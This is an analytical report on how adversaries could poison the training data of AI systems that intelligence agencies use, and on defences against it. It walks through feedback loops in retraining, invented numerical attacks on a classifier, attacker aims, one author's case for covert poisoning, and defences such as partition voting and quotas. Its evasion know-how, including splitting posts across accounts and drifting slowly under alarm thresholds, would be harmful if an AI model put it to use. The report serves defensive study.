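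An agency that buys trustworthy satellite images still has to label them, and if it relies on social media posts to do so, anyone with an account can influence the labels. Suppose the agency is training a model to recognise bomb damage and labels each image by checking whether people nearby reported a strike. False reports would then lead it to label a genuine image of an intact building as "damaged".

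An adversary can also change what a satellite photographs, for example by painting aircraft on a runway or parking inflatable tanks in a field. The fake picture of a bombed painting of an aircraft was believable because armies do use decoys. If nobody identifies the decoys, a model will learn from them as if they were real.

Operators' pictures often end up on social media as well. Vantor gave news organisations an image of Isfahan airport after an airstrike on 8 March, and Channels TV published it with AFP's story about fakes. Once an image like this is online, anyone can copy it, edit in fake damage and post it again. An agency that scrapes the web could collect both versions, but if it also buys images from the operator, it can compare them with the original.

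That comparison isn't always possible. According to Hvylya, Planet Labs imposed a two-week blackout on high-resolution images of the Middle East during the war, while the fakes were spreading. An agency with its own satellites could check a fake against its own images, but a contractor that relied on Planet Labs might have to wait. The contractor also couldn't safely reject every suspicious image. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that within five days of the start of the war, people were flagging real images as false.

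## How planted content steers a system that keeps retraining

In most poisoning experiments, researchers train a model once on a fixed dataset. An agency that follows current events has to keep retraining its models. The current model often helps label new material and decide what to collect, so planted content that changes one version can also affect the training data for the next.

### One round of retraining

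No agency has published how it retrains its models, so the table describes a typical procedure, inferred from how such systems generally work.

| Step | What the system does | What planted content can change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers new messages from its sources that match its keywords | How much material arrives on a subject, and from whom |
| Labelling | Rules or the current model assign weak labels | Which words go with which label |
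| Training | Fits a new model to the new messages, often together with older ones | The weight the model gives to each word or phrase |
| Selection | Ranks messages for analysts and suggests what to collect next | What analysts see, and what the next training set contains |

Analysts can correct labels only on the messages they see. If the model flags a wedding procession as a troop movement, an analyst opens the message, notices the mistake and may change the label. If the model scores a real convoy as harmless, nobody opens the message, and the wrong label goes into the next training set. False negatives should therefore last longer than false alarms in a system that relies on analysts for corrections.

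Analysts' searches can also strengthen the feedback loop. Someone who reads a planted report about a militia will probably search for more about it. If the system collects more of whatever analysts search for, it will then gather more of the planted pages.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, 2024) treats this whole cycle, from obtaining data to giving users predictions, as a single mathematical process. It proves what the process tends towards when feedback reinforces the model's predictions and when feedback works against them. The paper covers unintended loops, such as echo chambers and growing errors, whereas an attacker would deliberately exploit a loop that the system's owner had already built.

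### A worked example

The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. An agency collects 100,000 messages a month, split evenly between "military movement" and "other". The phrase "the bridge is closed tonight" appears in 90 of the movement messages and 10 of the others. A simple classifier weighs the phrase by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is in one class than in the other:

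(90 / 50,000) ÷ (10 / 50,000) = 0.0018 ÷ 0.0002 = 9

If a message contains no other clue, a ratio of 9 gives it a 90 per cent probability of being about a military movement.

An attacker then posts 170 harmless messages containing the phrase, perhaps complaints about roadworks. The system labels them "other", which is correct. That class now has 50,170 messages, and 180 of them contain the phrase:

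(90 / 50,000) ÷ (180 / 50,170) ≈ 0.0018 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 0.5

The phrase now counts slightly against a military movement, giving it a probability of about 33 per cent. The 170 poisoned messages make up about 0.17 per cent of the 100,170 in the training set, but 63 per cent of those that contain the phrase. A reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong with them, and the complaints about roadworks could be true.

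Older data weakens the effect. Suppose the agency trains on six months of messages with the same monthly counts, and the 170 planted messages arrived in one of those months. The phrase then appears in 540 movement messages (6 × 90) and 230 others (6 × 10 + 170):

(540 / 300,000) ÷ (230 / 300,170) ≈ 2.3

The phrase still points to a military movement, but with a probability of 70 per cent instead of 90.

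How long the effect lasts depends on how long the agency keeps its data. If it trains only on the latest month, the ratio returns to 9 at the next retraining. If it always uses the latest six months, the ratio stays at about 2.3 for six retrainings and returns to 9 when the planted month drops out. If it never discards anything, the ratio after *n* months is roughly:

90*n* / (10*n* + 170)

This gives 3.7 after one year, 5.3 after two and 7.0 after five. A long memory makes one month of planting less harmful but spreads the harm over years.

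The attacker can also keep posting. With a six-month window and 170 planted messages every month, the ratio falls to about 1.4 in the second month and just below 1 in the third, when the attacker has posted 510 messages. It reaches 0.5 in the sixth.

The attack would be harder than it looks in this example. Most messages contain other clues, and a language model that uses context might distinguish a bridge closed for repairs from one closed for tanks. The attacker also has to know that the phrase matters and get all 170 messages into the collection, for instance through coordinated accounts. An analyst who plotted the number of messages containing the phrase each month would see it jump from 100 to 270.

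### When the model labels its own training data

Every label in the example so far was correct, but errors can last longer if the current model assigns the labels. Suppose the agency starts a new dataset in the month of the planting and keeps everything it adds. Suppose also that the phrase about the bridge is the only clue in 30 of the 90 genuine movement messages each month. Whenever the ratio is below 1, the model labels those 30 messages "other". Of the messages containing the phrase, the dataset then gains 60 labeled as movement and 40 labeled "other" that month, instead of 90 and 10.

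| Month | Ratio with correct labels | Ratio with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planting) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2.35 | 1.03 |

With correct labels, the model misses the 30 messages each month in months 2 and 3, for a total of 60. When it labels its own data, it misses them each month from month 2 to month 6, for a total of 150, although the attacker posted nothing after the first month. If the agency had started with five clean months of data, the planting would have lowered the ratio only to 2.3, so the model would have kept labelling the 30 messages correctly and the loop would not have started.

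Researchers call this method self-training. A "teacher" model labels new data, a "student" model learns from those labels, and the student may become the next teacher. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the student repeatedly learns the teacher's mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias. The labels stop improving, and performance levels off after a few rounds. Three of the paper's six authors work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

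An agency that discards a poisoned model and trains a new one from scratch could still reproduce such errors if it keeps the labels the old model assigned. In an experiment with medical scans, *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) gave the model new random weights in every round, so mistakes could pass from one round to the next only through the labels. The results improved at first, then stalled and got worse as errors accumulated.

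Self-training becomes riskier when few labels come from people. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that confirmation bias grew as the number of human labels fell, and that training beyond 25 iterations did little to correct wrong labels. Agencies are likely to have few human labels for obscure languages and new armed groups, subjects on which there is also little other text to offset planted content. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), which studied models that adapt to a stream of new data, found that self-training alone could make them worse after they had processed enough examples.

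The errors in these studies were accidental. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) tested a deliberate attack on a system that learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The system guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on its guesses. A few labels leave many possible ways to label the rest, so an attacker can steer the guesses without changing any label. The attack required control of only 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data, whereas a comparable attack on fully labelled data, using correctly labelled examples, required 1 per cent.

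The owner of a system may not notice that self-training is going wrong, because the system can improve in other ways at the same time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining a model on data influenced by its own past outputs can make it more useful while amplifying its biases. How much the biases grow depends partly on how the model chooses labels. Suppose it gives each of 100 similar messages a 60 per cent probability of being about a military movement. If it always picks the likelier label, all 100 become "military movement", and the next model learns a probability close to 100 per cent. If it assigns labels at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 60 get that label, and the next model learns roughly the same 60 per cent. In experiments with images and language, *Data Feedback Loops* found that models behaving more like the random method tended to be more stable.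 But stability only limits how much a bias grows, so it wouldn't remove one that an attacker had planted.

*Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline* (2024) suggests continually updating and retraining a model so that it can handle new methods of attack. This makes sense against an attacker who disguises individual inputs to fool a finished model, but each retraining gives an attacker who plants training data another opportunity unless somebody checks the new data first.

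### What repeated stories do to event counts

Event datasets offer evidence of how repetition distorts what an automated system learns about the world. They use news reports to record who did what to whom, where and when, and researchers use them to track and forecast conflict. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, codes the news by machine, and ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, employs people to do it. According to *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of conflict events in the Horn of Africa, GDELT contains 563 million events and ACLED 1.3 million. Much of the gap exists because GDELT covers many kinds of events, including diplomatic statements, while ACLED concentrates on political violence and protest.

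It is fairer to compare counts of one kind of event in one country. *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone*, a set of lecture slides by Joshi from the Citadel, a US military college, gives counts of protests in India in 2016. GDELT recorded 59,422, ACLED 9,600 and ICEWS about 8,500. Like GDELT, ICEWS is machine-coded, so machine coding alone can't explain GDELT's total.

This is largely because one article can produce many rows. Joshi gives the example of a sentence in which the United States criticises Russia for deploying troops in Crimea, where a clash has injured civilians. GDELT turns it into three events: the criticism, the deployment and the clash. One Kashmir Times article produced 29 rows. Joshi merged rows that shared an article, place and event type, then rows that shared participants, place and event type. This reduced India's protest records for 2020 from 48,693 to 12,860,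 or 26 per cent of the original number. If the 2016 records shrank by the same proportion, about 15,700 would remain, still well above ACLED's count. Merging can also remove real events, since two protests by the same group in the same city would become one.

In Science, Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) checked GDELT's records against the articles behind them. Of 344,481 protest records with a working link, only 21 per cent pointed to a real protest once the team had removed duplicates, misclassified articles and protests that had only been planned. They also compared GDELT with a hand-coded dataset for Latin America and found an average correlation of 0.222, where 1 would mean that the two datasets rose and fell together exactly. The datasets agreed better during large surges, such as the protests in Venezuela in early 2014.

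An inflated count misled the news site FiveThirtyEight in 2014, even though nobody had planted any content. The site used GDELT to claim that there had been 2,285 kidnappings in Nigeria in the first four months of the year. After OpenNews questioned the figure, FiveThirtyEight published a correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) quotes. Media outlets had published many conflicting reports about the abduction of schoolgirls from Chibok, and GDELT did not always recognise that they described the same event, so one widely reported crime distorted the figures for the whole country. GDELT had also placed kidnappings with no stated location at the centre of Nigeria, which made that area look unusually dangerous.

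The same data also feeds forecasting models. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) used GDELT to help predict changes in the number of conflict deaths. Because several outlets might report the same event, the paper counted each event only once. According to Wang and colleagues, some other users have taken multiple records of an event as a sign of its importance. A model built that way would give extra weight to any story that a publishing network copied onto dozens of sites.

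Removing duplicates would only partly solve this. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) counts each web address once, because counting GDELT's rows greatly exaggerates the number of articles. An article with 29 rows is then counted once, but a story posted at 30 addresses is still counted 30 times. A method like Joshi's would catch those copies if they all gave the same details, but an attacker could get around it by changing the name of the town in each version.

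Human coders can recognize when two reports describe the same event, which protects ACLED against repetition. They may still believe a false report if no other source contradicts it. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* also notes that ACLED undercounts events in countries where the media have little access, so a false event there would make up a larger share of the data. There is no evidence that anyone has deliberately inflated either dataset.

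### Four aims and what each requires

An adversary could use planted content to hide an event, raise false alarms, shift blame or waste analysts' time. How much the adversary has to know depends on the aim.

Hiding an event takes the most knowledge, because the attacker has to know or guess which words the model associates with that kind of event, how the system will label the planted messages and roughly when it will retrain. An army planning an operation has an advantage, since it knows months ahead which bridge it will close. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) describes cybersecurity systems that collect warnings about software flaws from public sources, and suggests that an attacker could publish denials of a real flaw. This attack is simpler because the attacker needs to know only which flaw to deny and which sources the system reads.

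An attacker can also hide an event without affecting training. *ARBITRA* (2026) tests programs that read reports of cyberattacks and match them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attacker can reword a report so that it still describes the behaviour but lacks the terms these programs recognise. If an agency later trains on a program's output, the omission enters the training data.

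To raise a false alarm, the attacker has to know what the system treats as alarming, which is often easy to guess. Any system that watches for troop movements will react to reports of tanks near a border. *AuthRank* (2025) warns that adversaries can put false threat reports into the public feeds that language models read for cybersecurity teams. It adds that an AI agent may follow links from one planted document to the next and treat each as further evidence. Of the four, a false alarm is the most likely to attract an analyst's attention, so the attacker has to expect a correction. To change the model for longer, the attacker has to get it to treat ordinary words as alarming, for example by putting a common phrase into many messages that the labelling rule tags as military movements.

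To shift blame onto a third party, an attacker must know how analysts and their software recognise that party. *ARBITRA* cites Olympic Destroyer, malware used in a 2018 operation, as a false flag. Investigators attribute it to the Sandworm group, which had that knowledge about another group, Lazarus, and made the malware resemble Lazarus's work. The deception was in the malware and targeted investigators, so it wasn't data poisoning. But reports that repeated the false attribution could have taught a model to associate Sandworm's methods with Lazarus.

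Wasting analysts' time requires the least knowledge, because the attacker needs to know only which subjects the agency follows and how to get material collected. Suppose a team can read 200 alerts a day and normally receives 150 genuine ones. If an attacker adds 100 false alerts that look the same, 50 of the 250 go unread, and about 30 of those will be genuine. This works even if the model never learns from the planted messages. If analysts respond by marking whole groups of similar alerts as false, they may also train the next model to filter out genuine ones.

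An attacker with any of the four aims benefits from understanding the analysts as well as the software. Ray Goswami argues that an attacker can study analysts' priorities, domestic political pressures and cultural assumptions, then plant content that analysts are most likely to find quickly and believe. A model that learns from analysts' clicks and corrections could pick up those preferences too.

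### People who never see the planted item

Propaganda usually has to reach the person it is meant to influence. Hershkovitz (2026) argues in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that data poisoning differs because the user "may never see the original manipulation". The user sees only a search result, a classification or a recommendation from a system that has already absorbed it.

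In the invented bridge example, the planted messages are complaints about roadworks, which the model would not show to an analyst. Because of them, the model now ranks real reports of troop movements lower, so the analyst does not see those either. Training people to recognise propaganda would not help, because the planted messages never reach the analyst.

Hershkovitz adds that analysts and models often rely on the same public sources. An analyst who doubts a model's answer may check it against Wikipedia, find the same claim and take this as confirmation, although both came from the same false edit. The primer also warns that small errors can look like ordinary drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. An agency that responds by retraining on the latest public data may collect more of the material that caused the errors.

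The primer explains how poisoning could work better than it shows how often it happens. Its summary says data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but a later chapter describes attacks on the training of deployed language models as "largely theoretical". It presents four cases as prominent real-world examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the Pravda network, the work on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, and a controlled study of models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Carlini and colleagues put no false content online. In the warfarin study, poisoned data changed the predicted doses for 75 per cent of patients by an average of 93 per cent, but no real patient received those doses. None of the four cases involved an intelligence agency's model.

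Hershkovitz also points out that even if an attack fails, officials who suspect that a model has been poisoned may slow down, overrule it or stop using it. An adversary could therefore gain something just by making its attempts public, even without knowing whether any of them had worked.

### The case for American use

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should use data poisoning itself. He proposes secretly corrupting the training data of military AI systems in countries such as China and Russia so that, for instance, their drones fail to recognise American vehicles.

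Conti would do this under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action, meaning activities that influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must formally approve such an operation and notify Congress. Conti argues that it could take place in peacetime. He would use the main principles of the law of war as a guide, although he accepts that they aren't binding in those circumstances. Operations would have to target military systems, avoid excessive harm to civilians and offer a concrete military advantage.

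His argument would still work if corrupted data only made the model more likely to misidentify something, especially in combination with camouflage and decoys. The other side might stop trusting the model and return to slower human decisions, or it might keep using the model and would then make more mistakes.

Conti acknowledges a serious risk that adversaries could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly vulnerable because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. He also warns that if a weapon with a poisoned model killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington, and that poisoning could damage trust in AI generally.

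Planting content on the public web fits poorly with Conti's condition that operations aim only at military systems. Anyone can collect a public page, so an image meant to mislead a Chinese targeting model could also end up in the training data of a hospital, a newspaper or an American agency. Conti prefers to use insiders, which largely avoids this problem. He thinks an engineer working inside the adversary's programme would be the most likely to succeed, though also the riskiest to use, and suggests agents with access to laboratories, contractors or data stores. This preference suggests he doesn't consider public posts the most reliable way to reach a military model. The article expresses his own views, not US policy, and cites no operation in which a government has done this.

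### No public case of a poisoned intelligence model

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an adversary poisoning a model used by an intelligence agency, but officials have warned about the risk. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that a US Army official named Swanson was concerned that an adversary might deliberately target the military's training data. The article doesn't report an attack.

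The closest examples come from cybersecurity, where companies also build automated systems on public reports. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) lists a poisoning attack on VirusTotal, a public service where anyone can submit suspicious files, and credits the example to researchers at the security company McAfee. It also describes an experiment in which researchers wrote false threat reports with GPT-2, an early language model, and then poisoned a system that extracts facts from such reports. Intelligence agencies face similar difficulties with public data, but neither example shows that an agency's model changed.

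*Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's thesis from the US Marine Corps University, uses experiments on simulated data to compare data poisoning with altering a finished model's inputs as ways of deceiving an enemy's AI. Because the data was simulated, the thesis can't show whether an attacker could get planted material into a real military system.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that none have happened. An agency that discovered an attack would probably classify it, and an agency whose model slowly got worse at recognising one phrase might never look for a cause. An agency that did suspect poisoning would need the old training data to prove it, because it would have to find the planted items, retrain the model without them and show that the error went away. With only the finished model, it could show that the model was wrong but probably couldn't tell whether an adversary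 was responsible.

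## Defences and what they cost

To find planted items in old training data, an agency must have recorded where each item came from when it collected it. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends a signed database that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter old ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, developers should abort the run and search for changes.

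For a Telegram post, the record might contain the channel, the time of collection, a hash of the text, the label, and the rule or model that assigned the label. If an agency later learns that a hostile service runs the channel, it can find every post the channel contributed. But the record of where a post came from can't show whether the channel is hostile. According to the guidance, content credentials don't establish whether a file's content is true either. Hershkovitz adds that tracking a large pipeline produces enormous amounts of metadata, and that a log nobody can alter may conflict with privacy rules that require deletion.

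### Choosing and blocking sources

A developer collecting text from millions of domains can't have a specialist vet each one, as an agency with a few hundred regular sources can, so it usually admits every domain that isn't on a blocklist. Checking an address against a list takes almost no effort, but it doesn't catch the same text at an unlisted address. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), several European internet providers block rt.com, yet the Pravda network still carries sanctioned material. DFRLab also reported in March 2026 on News Time Romania, a channel that translates sanctioned Russian content for Romanian audiences.

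Blocklists can also remove the wrong sites. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi first searched Common Crawl for the network using addresses that contained "pravda", the Russian word for truth. A filter built that way would also delete the Ukrainian newspaper Ukrainska Pravda. Brandizzi then switched to a list of 306 domains compiled from published investigations, which is more precise but contains only sites that somebody has already exposed.

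The Latvian company Tilde filtered the training data for its language model, TildeOpen, by topic as well as by domain to keep out Russian state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion weights and was trained on two trillion tokens in 34 European languages. The developers first removed domains on public and custom blocklists, including sites banned in the EU for spreading propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used a topic model to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups and deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

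The rule selects text by subject, so it would remove both a state broadcaster's article about the war and an exiled journalist's, but would probably keep an article praising the government's hospitals. Bergmanis and colleagues also applied the topic rule only to Russian. Pro-Kremlin text in Serbian or Latvian had only to pass the domain lists and general quality filters. They trained on the Latvian material an average of 2.35 times to compensate for the shortage of text in smaller languages, so a planted Latvian page that passed the filters would have had more than twice the usual influence. Their benchmarks cover grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, and wouldn't show whether the filter changed what the model writes about Ukraine.

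A company that wants a good general model of European languages can reasonably accept losing 5 per cent of the Russian text, but that 5 per cent may be the part an intelligence agency most needs. A model trained on little Russian writing about war may misinterpret military slang or official euphemisms, and may fail to recognise a propaganda claim the next time it appears. Analysts also need to search the original articles to see when a claim first appeared and who repeated it.

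The agency could instead keep the material and label it with the outlet, its owner and the date. A developer can put this label at the start of each training document, in the hope that the model learns the text as one outlet's version of events. There is little evidence on how well this works for propaganda, and the model might learn the claim but not the label. It is safer to leave the documents out of the general model's training data, keep them in a labelled search index, and use them to train a separate classifier that recognises propaganda. Analysts could then find an RT article and see who published it. Common Crawl points out that its archive serves misinformation researchers as well as AI developers, which is a good reason to filter pages during training rather than delete them from the archive.

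### Copies, quotas and waiting periods

Before training, developers can reduce the influence of a story that appears at many web addresses by grouping near-identical copies. Bergmanis and colleagues used a program that compares runs of five words. It marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its runs have appeared before, and a document if more than half of it consists of duplicate paragraphs. This would catch most verbatim copies, but not a translation, which shares almost no runs of words with the original, or 30 versions that a language model has rewritten. The English data was too large for the program, so the team relied on whatever duplicate removal the datasets' curators had already done.

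Deleting copies also discards the record of how many publishers carried a story. An agency needs that record to follow another of the NSA's recommendations, which is to trust an item from a web crawl only if many different websites carry it. The Pravda network would easily pass this test because it has hundreds of sites, while a true report from the only newspaper in a small town would fail. The agency would do better to keep one copy for training, store the list of sites that carried it, and count independent owners instead of web addresses. Most of the work would be in finding out who owns the sites.

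A quota limits how much any one source can contribute. In the invented example of the closed bridge, 170 planted messages reduced the phrase's likelihood ratio from 9 to about 0.5. Suppose all 170 came from one account and the agency accepts at most 20 messages per account each month:

(90 / 50,000) ÷ (30 / 50,020) ≈ 3

The phrase still points to a military movement, with a probability of 75 per cent. The attacker now needs nine accounts to get all 170 messages in. The quota also discards honest material. A reliable local reporter who posts 200 times a month would lose 90 per cent of her posts, and she may be the best source on the province. The agency could exempt her, but that would give attackers a reason to steal her account.

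To stop an attacker who opens nine accounts, the agency has to recognise that the same people run them. Detectors look for signs such as identical wording or simultaneous posting, but when fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the real ones. Deleting every flagged account would remove 90 fake accounts and 198 real ones. Treating each suspected group as one source for the quota does less harm, because wrongly flagged accounts can still contribute something.

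The NSA guidance also suggests removing statistically unusual items before training. This works against crude poisoning, but Hershkovitz notes that attackers can make planted items look normal and that aggressive filtering removes rare but valid ones. In intelligence work, those valid items could include the first honest report of an unexpected attack.

A waiting period gives other people time to expose a source or remove a false edit. Politico exposed the Hanover Institute in the same month that the site published 124 reports, so an agency that held new pages for a month could have excluded them. The same delay would not have kept out the Pravda network, which published for years before the 2025 investigations. Waiting also makes the model a month out of date, which matters more for a classifier that has to recognise current slang than for a language model's general knowledge.

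### Outvoting the poisoned models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that tolerates a limited number of planted items without finding any of them, whereas the defences described so far depend on identifying suspicious text or sources. A fixed rule assigns each training item to one of *k* partitions, and the developer trains a separate model on each partition. Each model votes on the label for a new message, and the label with the most votes wins. Each planted item goes into only one partition, so it can change at most one model's vote.

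With two possible labels, the number of planted items that can't change the result is at least:

*ρ* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winning label and *n*₂ is the number for the other label. The value of *t* is 1 if the losing label would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because each model that switches labels narrows the gap by two votes.

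Suppose an agency trains 100 models. For a certain message, 62 vote for "military movement" and 38 for "other", which wins ties:

(62 − 38 − 1) / 2 = 11.5, rounded down to 11

If 11 models switch, the vote is 51 to 49 and the result stays the same. A twelfth switch makes it 50 to 50, and "other" wins the tie. The guarantee therefore covers 11 added or deleted items. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in different partitions.

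The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker writes the items. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the answer is right. If the honest data is misleading, the models will all make the same mistake.

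The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result on at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images. The equivalent figure was only nine for small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, and 20 for traffic signs. A harder task generally needs more examples per model, which leaves fewer models to vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no other defence can beat this approach by more than a constant factor, as long as the voting models learn from as few examples as possible.

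Tolerating 11 hostile items gives little protection against someone who can post 170 messages. If the rule spreads those messages at random over 100 partitions, about 82 partitions will receive at least one. Levine and Feizi allow any rule that depends only on the item itself, so an agency could assign messages by source, provided that each item includes its source. This use of the method is an inference from their proof. All the messages from one account would then go to the same partition, and the same vote of 62 to 38 would tolerate 11 hostile accounts, however much each posted. An attacker who sent the 170 messages from five accounts could change at most five votes.

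The protection weakens when an attacker can easily create many sources. If the attacker posts each message from a separate account, the messages again reach about 82 partitions. Brandizzi's 306 domains would reach about 95 if the agency treated each as a separate source, but only one if it assigned the whole list to a single partition. The agency has to define such groups before it collects the data. If software derives the groups from the training data, planted posts could change the groups and move honest items between partitions, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Partitioning by source also produces uneven models, since one may learn from a large news agency and another from a few dozen neighbourhood channels.

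Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with a billion weights and fine-tuned each copy to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5 per cent, to make the group choose a different tool. The group was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. But on one graphics processor, the time for an answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would bring the time back down but require far more hardware.

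The guarantee is much weaker for written summaries, because changing one token can change everything after it. In a separate experiment with 20 copies, the basic method could guarantee an average of only about the first six tokens against a single changed example. The protection was much stronger in practice. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10 per cent of the training examples, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9 per cent on a single model to 5.7 per cent on the group.

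All the copies started from the same pretrained model, so anything planted in its pretraining data would affect every vote. To protect against that, a developer would have to pretrain many separate models, each on a small part of the web. For large language models, the separate models would either be weak or cost an enormous amount to train.

### Checking a new model

The NSA guidance calls for checks each time a model receives new data or user feedback, which for an agency includes analysts' corrections. One check is to test the model on a fixed set of messages whose correct labels come from trusted sources, such as reports of confirmed troop movements. Attackers can't influence these labels by posting online, and the agency can run the same test on every version of the model.

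A random sample is a poor test for a narrow attack. If one message in 1,000 contains the phrase about the bridge, a random set of 500 messages has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. The agency therefore needs separate tests for the subjects an adversary would care about, and has to keep them private so nobody can plan around them. Even good tests will miss a backdoor if none of their messages contains the trigger.

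The agency can also run the old and new models on the same messages and have analysts examine the ones where the models disagree. According to the NSA guidance, slow changes are more likely to be ordinary drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. Speed alone is a weak test, because the start of a war also causes abrupt changes and an attacker can work slowly. Suppose an alarm sounds when a score moves five percentage points between monthly versions. An attacker who moves it two points a month never triggers the alarm but changes the score by 24 points in a year. Comparing each new model with a fixed older version as well as the latest one would reveal the gradual change.

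If a model writes something suspicious, an investigator may want to know which training document it came from. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, a program that searches a model's entire training data for exact runs of words from its output. In 360 test searches, it found the text every time and the right source document 357 times. But it needs the complete training data, which rules out most open-weight models as well as closed ones. For one open model, OLMo 3, the search index took up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to build. Because SimpleTrace matches exact wording, it also misses claims that the model learned from differently worded pages.

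Other tools look for backdoors in the model itself, for example by searching for a small change to the input that always produces the same answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that defences at this stage need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. An agency using a closed commercial model has neither its internals nor its original training data. Hershkovitz reports that many of the best detectors do little better than chance when less than 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, and most web-scale attacks in published experiments used far less than that.

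### Repairing a poisoned model

Retraining has good support as the most reliable fix once harmful text has entered a model's weights. Hershkovitz says this of retraining on verified clean data, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training items without starting again, often leaves some of the effect behind. DFRLab makes the stronger claim that "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

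Further training on clean data isn't a dependable repair. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a version trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly in Danish, and found that the extra training only modestly reduced how often the model reproduced long passages from its original data. However, a third of the new text came from the old dataset, so the experiment may understate how much a model forgets. Some effects fade without a full retrain, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, but nobody can guarantee that they will in a particular case.

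An agency that trains its own model and keeps earlier versions can go back to one from before the planted items arrived. This takes minutes, but the agency loses whatever the model has learned since. It also has to discard any labels the poisoned model assigned.

An agency that trains separate models on separate partitions of its data can also delete the planted posts and retrain only the affected models, which removes the posts' influence completely. If the posts are in five of 100 partitions, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain every model. Ghitu and Wicker could train and deploy their 500 copies in under two hours on one graphics processor, so retraining five would take about a minute.

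The cost of a full retrain also depends on the model. Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of graphics-processor time, so retraining it would cost about $3 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, not counting data cleaning. A small classifier might take an afternoon to retrain. Even a full retrain fails if the agency can't identify the planted material, because the new model will learn from it too.

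If the problem is one known false claim in a purchased model, the agency may be able to avoid the damage without changing the weights. It could give the model accurate documents on the subject with each question and have analysts check the answers against them. The false claim would stay in the model and might appear in answers to other questions. DFRLab's claim is therefore roughly right when someone must be sure that every effect is gone from a large, finished model, but it is wrong as a general rule.

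### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance calls split-view and frontrunning poisoning viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. Its remedies for both largely follow those of Carlini and colleagues. It acknowledges that filtering web crawls is "a best-effort endeavor" and that prescribing precise methods is impractical. Organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

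If there are few poisoned items, the guidance recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber them. This should help against a false claim, but later results from Souly and colleagues suggest that it would do little against a backdoor.

Australia's cyber agency issued separate guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The revised text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, tells organisations to store outside data on isolated systems and test it before use. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) lists this quarantine among the revision's main additions. The guidance also recommends using reputable suppliers where possible.

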